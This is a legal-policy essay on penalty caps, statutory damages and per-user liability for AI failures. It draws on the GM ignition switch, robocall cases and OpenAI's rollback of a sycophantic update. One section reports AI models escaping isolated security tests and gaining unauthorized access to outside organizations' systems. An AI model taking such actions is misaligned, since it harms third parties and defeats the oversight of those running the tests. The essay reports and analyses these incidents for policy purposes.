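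These amounts were still current in August 2026, according to Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill that would change them. The law requires the next inflation adjustment by December 1, 2026, and the new amounts will cover violations from January 2027. The adjustment will hardly affect the number of products needed to reach the ceiling, because it applies to both amounts. If prices had risen by 20 percent, for example, the amounts would round to $140,000 and $20.575 million, and a company would reach the ceiling with its 147th product.

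Two recent penalties show how little reach matters above this level. In 2023, the shopping company HSN agreed to pay $16 million for failing to promptly report a defect in about 5.4 million handheld steamers, according to *Strong Enforcement Tools Are Needed to Protect Americans from Unsafe Products* (Griffin, 2026). HSN had received 91 reports of injuries before it told the agency. In 2025, Royal Sovereign agreed to pay $16.025 million, the maximum the law allowed according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), over roughly 33,000 portable air conditioners. HSN had sold more than 160 times as many products but paid slightly less, about $3 per steamer compared with $486 per air conditioner. Royal Sovereign also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of failing to report the hazard.

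Peter Feldman, now the CPSC's acting chairman, wrote in 2021 that the ceilings might be too low to deter online platforms with revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars. In August 2026, Welch and four other Democratic senators introduced the CAP Act, which would remove the series ceiling and raise the maximum for each violation to $250,000. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a companion House bill on November 20 (*Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

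Under the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (2026), HSN would have faced a maximum penalty of $1.35 trillion for its steamers. The CPSC would still have to consider the size of the business and the severity of the risk, so it would ask for far less. But a company can't predict its actual penalty from a maximum that high. The New Mexico judge in Meta's case faced a similar problem when penalties for the privacy violations the jury counted came to $219.5 billion at the full rate.

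A penalty based on the cost of delay would avoid both extremes. If a defect causes $1 million in injuries a day, a company that keeps quiet for 100 days should expect to pay about $100 million for the delay, including compensation to victims. Under current law, penalties for reporting a hazard late generally depend on the number of products rather than the number of days.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

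General Motors (GM) reached a similar ceiling over a defect that was both widespread and deadly. The ignition switch in several of its small-car models could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. The engine would then lose power, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* reports that GM engineers knew the switch moved too easily before production began in 2002. A prototype had failed the company's own specification, but the engineer in charge approved the switch. GM considered fixing it in 2004 and 2005, after drivers experienced sudden stalls, but the engineers decided that the stalls were not a safety problem and sent dealers tips for avoiding them. The company also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car and made shutoffs much less common.

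At a dollar each, changing the keys of all 2.6 million cars that GM eventually recalled would have cost $2.6 million. CNNMoney (2015) reports that the defect killed 124 people. The change was plainly worth making, and liability scaled to harm, or even liability with a fairly low cap, would have given GM enough reason to make it if the company had expected the deaths. But the engineers apparently had not connected the stalls with the airbags. Damages can't deter harm that a company doesn't foresee, but a duty to investigate complaints might have led GM to find the connection sooner.

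By the spring of 2012, GM staff had found the safety defect in the ignition switch and knew of several fatal crashes in which it might have played a part. Federal law gave the company five working days to report a safety defect after identifying it, but GM took about 20 months. Some employees kept the investigation outside the usual recall process, and for about a year dealers kept selling used cars with GM's assurance that the ignition systems met safety standards.

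The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles car recalls, had missed the defect too. It reviewed airbag failures in the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models, in 2007 and 2010. Both times it concluded that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014). GM had not told the agency about the switch.

GM announced a recall of 619,122 cars on February 7, 2014, and over the next seven weeks expanded it twice, to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company admitted that it had reported the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million, about $16 per vehicle. The law allowed a penalty of $7,000 per vehicle but capped the total at $35 million for a related series of violations, so 5,000 cars, 0.2 percent of those recalled, were enough to reach the cap. GM also owed $7,000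 a day for late answers to the agency's questions.

When GM was fined in May 2014, the switch was linked to 13 deaths (Barajas, 2014, *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*). GM hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run a compensation fund, which received 4,343 claims and rejected 91 percent of them (Fortune, 2015). The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid at least $1 million for each death. The final toll was more than nine times the May 2014 figure, so a regulator relying on confirmed deaths would have badly underestimated the danger.

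In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the switch defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if GM gave up $900 million, accepted an independent monitor and met the agreement's other terms. By September 2016, GM had paid roughly $2 billion in penalties and settlements over the switch, according to Fortune (2016).

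| Payment | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's penalty for late reporting | $35 million | the legal ceiling |
| Compensation fund | $594.5 million | deaths and injuries of 399 people |
| Criminal settlement | $900 million | agreement with prosecutors |
| The same NHTSA penalty without a ceiling (hypothetical) | $15.3 billion | $7,000 for each vehicle recalled in the United States |

The regulator's penalty was only 6 percent of what the fund paid to victims. Without the ceiling, it could have been 26 times that payout, which is more than deterrence seems to require. Neither figure measures the harm from late reporting, which is the deaths and injuries that a recall in 2012 would have prevented. There were fewer of these than the total, since some of the crashes happened before 2012.

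The criminal case against GM made up for much of the penalty that the ceiling had ruled out, but only because GM had concealed the defect. A company that was slow to act but hid nothing might have paid only the $35 million and whatever its victims could win in court. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx asked Congress to raise the ceiling to $300 million, but in December 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million. It also raised the penalty per vehicle to $21,000, so a carmaker still reached the ceiling with 5,000 vehicles.

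It is hard to know whether a higher penalty ceiling would have made GM act sooner. The prosecutors describe employees who delayed the recall until the company could fully present and explain the problem, which doesn't sound like a calculation about penalties. NHTSA's consent order addresses that habit by forbidding GM from postponing a meeting about a recall because it hasn't yet found the cause of a defect or a remedy. A similar rule would suit AI developers, who can often withdraw a faulty model long before they understand what went wrong.

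### How OpenAI recalled a chatbot update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 was in effect a voluntary recall. GM had to manufacture replacement parts and persuade owners to bring in their cars, but OpenAI only had to restore the previous version of the model, which required nothing from users. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight and that the company expected to finish restoring it for paying users later that day.

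Users' complaints had revealed the problem. According to The Decoder, training had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" that people click when they like an answer. The company later said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch and would add an early "alpha" testing phase (*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*).

OpenAI also published a detailed account of the failure, which Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. It serves part of the purpose of a recall report, because other developers can use it to check their own models for the same fault.

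Under a test like the CPSC's, the update would have shown a consistent pattern of defect and exposed an enormous number of users. The severity is less certain. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky choices. The expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off probably would not have required a report, but credible complaints that it was encouraging people to do dangerous things probably would have, even before anyone had confirmed an injury.

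No American recall law clearly applies to such a case. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" that people buy or use, which probably excludes a hosted chatbot. California's SB 53 comes closer, since it requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it mainly covers incidents involving catastrophic risks or loss of control over a model, so flattery is almost certainly not covered.

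OpenAI's quick response is encouraging for failures that are common and easy to see, like flattery that anyone could spot within a few messages. An update that gives dangerous advice to fifty people out of 100 million would not cause a similar wave of complaints, and the ignition switch may be a better guide to how long it would go unnoticed. The switch killed about one person for every 21,000 cars recalled, over several years, and each death could look like an ordinary crash. When failures are this rare, a large user base produces useful warnings only if someone collects the reports and looks for a pattern.

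### Deadlines that depend on the danger

The table applies the earlier formula to four invented AI failures. The expected loss per user is the chance of an injury or other loss on a given day, multiplied by the average size of that loss.

| Failure | Users | Expected loss per user per day | Cost of each day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spelling in a specialist tool | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 |
| Flattery that wastes time, in a popular chatbot | 100 million | $0.01 | $1 million |
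| Wrong drug doses in a hospital tool | 10,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| Dangerous medical advice in a popular chatbot | 100 million | $0.20 | $20 million |

The hospital tool's failure is more urgent than the chatbot's flattery, although the chatbot has 10,000 times as many users. A regulator could require the developer to report either medical failure and withdraw the faulty system within hours, allow several days for the flattery, and leave the spelling for the next update. The regulator would rarely have such precise figures on the first day, but a rough estimate is enough to choose between a deadline of hours and one of weeks.

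The penalty for missing a deadline could start from the same daily cost, minus what the developer will pay the people it injures. For the dangerous medical advice, the CPSC's current cap of $17.15 million would be less than the cost of one day's delay, so a developer that missed the deadline by a day would face no further penalty for waiting longer.

Withdrawing a faulty model also leaves some of the danger in place. If a chatbot has told someone to stop taking a medicine, that person is still at risk after the developer replaces the model. If the developer has records of the conversations, it could search them for the bad advice and warn the people who received it. Such warnings would probably prevent more injuries than a general notice, but the conversations are private, so the law would have to limit what else the developer could do with them.

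Restoring an older version can bring back flaws that the update had fixed. A duty to report when in doubt could also overwhelm a regulator, because popular chatbots give some wrong answers every minute. It would make more sense to require reports of error patterns and of any single answer that may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

None of this works for models that people download and run themselves, so most of the precautions for those have to come before release.

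## When multiplied awards become excessive

Congress capped the penalties for hiding a product defect, but it set no cap on total damages under the federal robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. A person who receives an unlawful prerecorded call can recover $500, or their actual loss if that is greater, and a court can triple the sum for willful calls. Few people would object to a company paying $500 for one illegal call, but they disagree about whether that rate is still fair when a million calls bring the total to $500 million.

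### Nearly two million robocalls

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of promoters. From 2012 to 2015 it ran a campaign to win back people who had left, and by the end an automated system let it place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, who had quit as a promoter, received five recorded messages on her home phone in April 2015. She sued on behalf of everyone who had received such calls. In 2019 a jury in Oregon found that ViSalus had placed 1,850,440 of them unlawfully, according to *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (Tallman, 2022), and multiplication did the rest:

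1,850,440 × $500 = $925,220,000.

(Insurance Journal (2020) gives the count as 1,850,436, which matches the class's share of the award. The court awarded Wakefield $2,000 separately, which covers the other four calls.)

The violation was partly technical. People had given ViSalus their phone numbers when they enrolled, but its forms lacked a written disclosure that federal rules had required since October 2013. Nearly two months after the verdict, the Federal Communications Commission retroactively excused the company from that requirement. The waiver came too late to help because ViSalus had chosen not to argue consent at trial.

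ViSalus asked the trial judge, Michael Simon, to cut the damages to $1 per call at most, or less than $2 million in total, but he refused. He wrote that, under the company's view, a lawful penalty for one violation would become unlawful if the defendant committed the violation enough times (SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Ninth Circuit likely to decide $925 million damages verdict against ViSalus*). That is a good objection to any reduction in the penalty per violation as violations increase, because it favors the companies that break the law most often.

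### A test from a 66-cent overcharge

In October 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered Simon to reconsider the award. It accepted that every unwanted call was a concrete injury, so *TransUnion* did not bar the claims. But it held that the constitutional guarantee of due process can limit the total award even when the amount for each violation is lawful.

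The court took its test from *St. Louis, I. Mt. & So. Ry. Co. v. Williams* (Van Devanter, 1919). In 1915, the railway overcharged Dicksey and Lucy Williams 66 cents each for train tickets in Arkansas, according to the Arkansas court's opinion on case.law. Each won a penalty of $75, about 114 times the overcharge. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, saying that a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

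The justices declined to compare the $75 penalty with one passenger's 66-cent overcharge, because the state had an interest in making railways charge the legal fares and there were "numberless opportunities" to overcharge. The arithmetic supports their reasoning, since hardly anyone sues over 66 cents, and if one in every 114 overcharged passengers did, the penalties would roughly cancel the railway's gain.

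In *ViSalus*, the Ninth Circuit told trial judges to compare the total award with what the statute's goals of compensation, deterrence and punishment require. They should also consider the award per claimant, how long the violations lasted, how culpable the defendant was, whether the breach was substantive or technical, and what courts have awarded in similar cases. According to LexBlog, the court saw more reason for concern when liability is strict and nobody has quantified the actual loss. A penalty for merely exposing people to a faulty AI model could easily have both features.

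Still, the court expected to find a total excessive "only very rarely". Legislatures may choose to punish, and they can limit damages when they want to. The federal law on debt collectors, for example, caps class damages at $500,000 or 1 percent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less.

Simon then avoided the constitutional question. In February 2024 he ordered a claims process and said the award was unlikely to be a problem if 15 percent or less of the class took part. He might return the unclaimed money to ViSalus. Fifteen percent of the award is $139 million, and Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, complains that the judge never explained why that amount would be acceptable. This is an odd way to set a penalty, because the amount depends on how many people file claims rather than on how badly ViSalus behaved.

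### How far judges cut

Judges who reduce an award have no agreed method for choosing the new figure. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com*, a marketing company placed about 3.2 million calls in one week to promote a film. At $500 per call, the damages came to $1.62 billion. The trial judge cut them to $10 per call, and another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, approved the cut in 2019. According to Mintz's *TCPA Class Action Update* (2019), the company had reasonably believed it had consent to call. That belief explains why the judge reduced the award, but not why he chose $10.

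In 2022 a jury found that Premier Nutrition had deceived New York buyers of Joint Juice, a drink it marketed for joint pain. They had spent about $1.5 million on 166,249 units. One section of New York law sets damages of at least $50, and another sets at least $500. The buyers asked for both amounts for each unit, a total of $91 million, but Judge Richard Seeborg allowed only the $50, or $8.3 million in all. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back. Inside Class Actions reports that Seeborg had used the Supreme Court's test for punitive damages instead of the one from *ViSalus*, and that the appeals court expressed no opinion on whether $8.3 million was the right amount.

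On remand, the buyers asked for $500 per unit, or $83 million. In the Northern District of California's *Order Awarding Statutory Damages of $8.3 Million on Remand* (2025), Judge Seeborg again awarded $8.3 million. He found that Premier had kept advertising the drink despite studies showing no benefit, but that buyers had lost only money and hope. The buyers' lawyers conceded that they knew of no reason any particular amount below $83 million would be improper.

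Seeborg at least took his $50 figure from the legislature. A procedural rule bars classes from recovering statutory damages in New York's own courts, but federal courts don't apply that rule. The buyers' class claim was therefore worth about $1.5 million in state court and up to $91 million in federal court.

| Case | Violations | At the full rate | After review | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
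| *Golan* (calls about a film) | 3,242,493 | $1.62 billion | $32.4 million | 2% |
| Joint Juice, second ruling | 166,249 | $83.1 million | $8.3 million | 10% |
| *ViSalus* | 1,850,440 | $925 million | about $139 million, if 15% claim | 15% |

In copyright cases, defendants have had less success arguing that awards are excessive. Tushnet (2025), in *court once again reduces false advertising statutory damages award to 10% of request*, remarks that the argument never works there. Courts have upheld an award of $675,000 against an individual who downloaded and shared thirty songs.

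### The part that should grow and the part that should not

In *Surprisingly Punitive Damages* (2014), the law professor Bert Huang divides an award into a variable part, which should grow with the number of victims, and a fixed part, which the defendant should pay only once. Compensation belongs in the variable part. On his account, the total becomes excessive when courts multiply the fixed part too. Many statutes also add money to encourage people to sue over small losses, but this incentive is unnecessary once people join their claims in one lawsuit.

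Suppose a statute awards $1,000 for a nuisance that costs each victim $50. The other $950 is there to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

| Claimants | $1,000 for each | $50 for each, plus $950 once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1,000,000,000 | $50,000,950 |

The statute may have worked well when victims sued individually. If one in twenty of the million victims sues, 50,000 people collect $1,000 each. The company pays $50 million, which equals the harm, just as it would under the damages multiplier. If a class action covers all million victims, the company pays $1 billion for the same conduct, or twenty times the harm. Scheuerman argued similarly in *Due Process Forgotten* (2009) that class actions and statutory damages both exist to make small claims worth bringing, so using them together risks too much deterrence.

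In practice, $950 would not pay for a class action. The Joint Juice court awarded the buyers' lawyers almost $6.9 million in fees, more than four times what the buyers had spent on the drink. When a statute makes a losing defendant pay those fees, it already covers the fixed part at its actual cost. The TCPA doesn't do this, so the lawyers' fees come out of the class's money, and if a court cut the award to the amount of the victims' losses, the victims would receive less than they lost.

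It is also hard to tell how much of the $950 is an inducement. Some of it may make up for violators who never end up in court. If only one unlawful campaign in five reaches court, the variable part should be $250, and the company should pay about $250 million. Statutes rarely make this clear, since most combine compensation, deterrence and punishment in one lump sum, as Tallman noted in *ViSalus*. A judge would have to guess, and with a million claimants, every $100 moved from the fixed part to the variable part adds $100 million to the award.

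### Letting damages run concurrently

A criminal court can convict someone on ten counts and let the ten prison terms run at the same time. *Concurrent Damages* (Huang, 2014) proposes giving judges the same option in civil cases. The judge would recognize every violation, then group the ones that overlap and award damages once for each group.

Huang describes a hacker who spies on university staff by breaking into their email, under a law that awards at least $1,000 per intrusion. The first few break-ins reveal most of a victim's secrets, and later ones add little. The number of intrusions may also depend on an irrelevant setting. A week of spying takes seven log-ins and costs the hacker $7,000 if the email program logs the victim out every night, but it takes 2,016 log-ins and costs about $2 million if the program does so every five minutes. A judge who ran the counts concurrently for each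 victim would award $1,000 in both cases.

Fraud against the government raises the same difficulty. One contractor sent more than 9,000 invoices under a single tainted contract worth $3 million. Because each invoice carried a minimum penalty, the contractor faced more than $50 million in penalties. If it had billed monthly over two years, it would have committed 24 violations.

Concurrent damages have an advantage over the cut in *Golan* because they leave the price of an illegal call at $500 and change only how the violations add up. If $10 becomes the accepted price, a company that makes a hundred illegal calls will expect to pay only $1,000. Huang also objects that constitutional limits can only reduce awards, although a fixed sum per violation can be too small as well as too large, for instance when each new intrusion does more damage than the last.

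But grouping by victim only prevents repeated counts for the same person. If ViSalus called each person four times on average, it reached 462,610 people, and at $500 per person it would still owe $231 million. To reduce that total, a court would have to group victims together or separate the inducement to sue from the rest of the award. Judges would also differ in how they grouped violations, a risk that Huang accepts, and a statute that requires $500 "for each such violation" may not let them group violations at all. Illinois avoided the issue for biometric data by passing a statute that limits each person to one recovery.

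### Many juries punishing one act

Punitive damages can be duplicated even when no statute fixes the amount. Suppose all fifty people injured by the faulty chatbot update sue separately, and each jury decides that releasing it deserves a total punishment of $20 million and awards that amount. The developer then pays $1 billion in punitive damages for one decision, because the juries have awarded what Huang calls the fixed part fifty times.

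The Supreme Court addressed a related problem in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). A Utah couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their insurer, after a trial that focused heavily on the company's conduct nationwide. The Court struck down the punitive award. It held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and warned that punishing a company for its treatment of other people could lead to it being punished repeatedly for the same conduct.

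In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court went further and held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. The widow of an Oregon smoker had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state. The Court still allowed juries to consider injuries to others when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that "this nuance eludes me", and many jurors would probably struggle with the distinction too. The $79.5 million award eventually stood because Oregon's highest court upheld it again on state-law grounds.

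If juries followed *Philip Morris* exactly, each of the fifty would punish the developer only for its own claimant's injury. Fifty awards of $400,000 would then total the intended $20 million. The *State Farm* limit of nine times compensation would allow far more. If each claimant received $2 million in compensation, punitive awards could reach $18 million per case, or $900 million in total.

*Philip Morris* also makes it harder to use the damages multiplier, which charges the company for harm to people who don't sue. A single class-wide award would avoid punishing the company repeatedly for the same conduct while still accounting for those people. Sharkey's *The Future of Classwide Punitive Damages* (2013), whose abstract Public Citizen published, argues that punitive damages suit class-wide treatment because they have a "distinctly societal element". One jury would decide the punishment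 for the whole episode. That seems workable for a privacy violation that affected everyone alike, but less so for fifty different medical injuries, where a court would need separate evidence about each person.

### Does a large company need a large number?

The Joint Juice buyers argued that Premier and its parent company were too rich for $8.3 million to matter to them. Seeborg replied that the amount was a proportionate penalty for $1.4 million in sales of a product the company no longer sold. The standard theory of deterrence supports his focus on the harm rather than the company's wealth, because a precaution that saves more than it costs is a good investment for a company of any size.

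Large companies don't always work that way. Senior managers may never look at a $1 million risk in a business with $100 billion in revenue, but a possible $1 billion judgment will reach the board. Managers may also underestimate the chance of failure, and Huang leaves open whether overconfident firms need the threat of inflated awards. Suppose the developer of the faulty update puts the chance of the defect at 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. If liability is $100 million, the developer calculates an expected cost of $100,000 and skips the $500,000 test. If liability is $1 billion, it calculates an expected cost of $1 million and runs the test.

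But a developer with an accurate estimate would face the same $1 billion, which is ten times the harm, and might keep a useful product off the market. A legislature can't set one rate for overconfident companies and another for realistic ones. Requiring developers to estimate and report such risks seems a more direct way to correct overconfidence than multiplying everyone's liability by ten.

### What the limit means for AI developers

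Courts would probably reduce the most extreme per-user penalties for AI failures but leave many excessive ones in place. At $500 for each of 100 million exposed users, the faulty update would cost its developer $50 billion, 500 times the losses of the fifty people it injured. Seeborg rejected an award of 56 times the buyers' losses but accepted one of almost six times those losses. A penalty of $10 per user would total $1 billion, ten times the injured people's losses, and a court might well uphold it. That would still be far more than deterrence requires if the injured people also recover their losses.

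The reason for the violation would matter too. Under the *ViSalus* factors, a developer that accidentally released a flaw and withdrew it within days has a strong case that a multiplied award is excessive. That argument is weak for a developer that secretly stored its users' voiceprints for years, because the violation was deliberate, persistent and more than a technicality.

Most developers would never get a ruling on whether an award is excessive, because a judge considers the total only after the defendant has lost. Wakefield sued in 2015, and more than eight years later the court still had not decided how much ViSalus could lawfully owe. Plaintiffs use the threat of statutory damages to "bludgeon defendants into settling", according to Jenner & Block's *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*. The firm takes the defendants' side, but defendants do have a reason to settle. If a developer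 has a 10 percent chance of losing a $50 billion case, and a court might keep 2 to 15 percent of the award, its expected bill is between $100 million and $750 million. It may settle a weak claim for a sum in that range, so the statutory rate can affect what it pays even if no court enforces that rate in full.

Penalties paid to a state fall under a different part of the Constitution, the ban on excessive fines, which prohibits penalties grossly disproportionate to the offense. That standard is similarly vague. In New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, the judge reduced the penalty to about 11 percent of the full amount, and Meta still calls it excessive.

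Legislatures could spare judges much of this guesswork by defining the two parts of an award separately. For the faulty update, the variable part could be the $2 each user lost, and the fixed part could be the claimants' reasonable legal fees. A court would have little reason to reduce that total if $2 was a fair estimate.

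## Whether user numbers measure the danger of an AI system

A penalty of $2 per exposed user matches the harm only if each extra user adds about $2 of harm. That is roughly true when a product poses a similar small risk to every user, but it can be badly wrong when some products are much riskier than others or when a handful of people create most of the danger.

### A million users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The table gives the percentages from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the number of people each represents, to illustrate how problems grow as more people use a system.

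| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | With 800 million users | With 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same, although OpenAI warned that its estimates might shift significantly as its methods and users' behavior changed.

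Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several of these signs. The weekly figures also don't give a yearly total, because the 1.2 million people might be the same ones every week, or the group might change from week to week and include many more people over the year.

A count of affected users may include people who are well. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and a detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 other users. It will flag about 17 people in every 10,000, and about 10 of them will be false alarms.

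Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in distress would not measure the harm ChatGPT does, since many of them would be in distress without it. A suicide hotline would also have a high count, because people call it when they are already in distress.

A developer has more control over how its model responds than over how many of its users are in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 percent, both in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in those about other serious mental health symptoms. The number of users in distress need not have changed, so a penalty for each of them would not have rewarded the improvement. Liability for actual injuries would have fallen if the better responses prevented some.

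The differences between models are large. In August 2026, the AI evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model. Three older models, including GPT-4o, did so in 69 to 82 percent.

Suppose a chatbot with 1 billion users has the 2 percent rate, and a rival with 100 million has the 36 percent rate. If 0.07 percent of each chatbot's users have psychosis or mania, the larger chatbot reinforces the symptoms of 14,000 people and the smaller one those of 25,200. (The real numbers would probably be lower, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult cases.) Under a per-user penalty, the larger company would pay ten times as much, although its chatbot harms fewer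 people. User numbers are a reasonable guide to how the harm from one product changes as it grows, but they are a poor way to judge which of two products is more dangerous.

### One dangerous user, or none

User numbers are even less informative about deliberate misuse. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by that September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so there was roughly one referral for every 5 million weekly users. Some of the people OpenAI referred may never have hurt anyone, and it has surely missed others, but the figure suggests that the gravest misuse involves very few users.

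If a developer's penalty is $10 per user, someone planning an attack adds $10 to it, and so does someone looking for a soup recipe. A hacking tool with 5,000 customers could do more damage than a chatbot with a billion users if one customer used it to shut down a power grid.

Harm-scaled liability handles this case better, provided the law holds the developer responsible for what its customer did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that outsiders cause, and argues that AI companies should likewise bear clear responsibility when others misuse their systems.

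Several security tests have shown that an AI agent's victims may not be its users. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic reached two of the organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

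Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR, an independent AI evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions.

The three organizations in Anthropic's July report were victims of tests that involved no customers. A law might still count them as exposed, since the models reached them, but a penalty of $10 for each would total $30. One of the three models was an internal research model, and all three ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds before a general release. The company says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. In this respect, the test versions were more dangerous than the versions with many users.

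Companies may also use their strongest models internally for long periods before releasing them to the public. Kierans and colleagues warn that such models could have broad permissions and remain invisible to regulators. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies internal use as one of the limits of product liability and prefers negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. A negligence claim doesn't require a sale, so an organization could bring one if a test model broke into its systems.

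### Who counts as a user

Where user numbers track the danger, someone still has to decide how to count users. The table applies a penalty of $10 per person to four ways of counting ChatGPT's users.

| People counted | Number | Penalty at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, late 2026 | 1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Weekly users of voice features, late 2026 | 250 million | $2.5 billion |
| Paying users, late 2026 | more than 100 million | more than $1 billion |
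| Paying business users, early 2026 | more than 9 million | more than $90 million |

ClawBeat reports the number of voice users, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gives the number of paying users. Search Engine Land gives the number of business users and a total of 900 million weekly users at that time. The right count depends on the failure. A flaw that affects only the voice features does not expose the other 950 million people. The date of the count also matters, because ChatGPT gained 300 million weekly users in less than a year.

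Companies can count accounts more easily than people. One person may have separate accounts for work and home, while a family may share one. A service that doesn't require a login may count the same person once per device. If liability were set at $10 per user, an error of 50 million people would change the amount owed by $500 million.

Counting users is harder when businesses build their own products on someone else's model. Suppose a chain of clinics puts a developer's model into an app for 2 million patients, and liability is $10 per user. The developer's records may show one customer, so it owes $10 if only customers count and $20 million if patients do. If the law also charges the clinics for those patients, the two companies owe $40 million in total for exposing the same 2 million people. The developer could require its customers to report how many people they serve, but they would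 then have a reason to underreport.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model without telling the developer, so nobody knows how many people use it. A single download might end up in a product with 10 million users or go unused on a student's laptop. If a state has to prove the number of exposed users, a developer could weaken the state's case by publishing the weights. But the developer could then no longer withdraw a faulty model, which makes everyone less safe.

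A charge based on user counts would also discourage developers from collecting them. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, when society relies heavily on them to do both. OpenAI chose to publish its estimates of users in distress. If a state could demand $5,000 for each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, the company could owe $6 billion, and its lawyers would probably advise it never to publish such a figure again.

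### How developers might respond to a charge per user

A penalty for each exposed user is meant to make models safer, and it does encourage some improvements. A developer can halve its expected penalty by halving the chance that an update contains a dangerous defect, but making the defect half as harmful without removing it doesn't change the penalty. The developer can also reduce the penalty by having fewer users.

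If an update has a 1 percent chance of a defect and the penalty is $10 per exposed user, each user adds 10 cents to the expected penalty. A developer will want to drop anyone who brings in less than that, which mostly means people who use the free version. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. If OpenAI dropped everyone else, its maximum penalty would fall by about 92 percent without any improvement in the model.

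When a developer drops users, the effect on total harm depends on what those users do next. Suppose a chatbot injures 2 in every million users a year, and its developer drops a million of them. If half stop using chatbots and half switch to a rival that injures 10 in every million, yearly injuries in the group rise from 2 to 5. Raising prices could also push users to a more dangerous rival. The users who stay may be the more vulnerable ones, since people who depend on a chatbot to an unhealthy degree may be among the most willing to pay for it.

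Narrower access reduces risk when it is temporary and the developer uses the time to look for problems. A developer could give each update to 1 million people for a week before releasing it to the other 99 million. That would be long enough to notice a flaw that annoys or flatters almost everyone, but it would work less well for rare severe failures. The faulty update injures fifty people in 100 million, so a trial with 1 million would cause half an injury on average and would have about a 61 percent chance of causing none. Limiting the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers can also prevent serious misuse, although it may hardly change the number of users.

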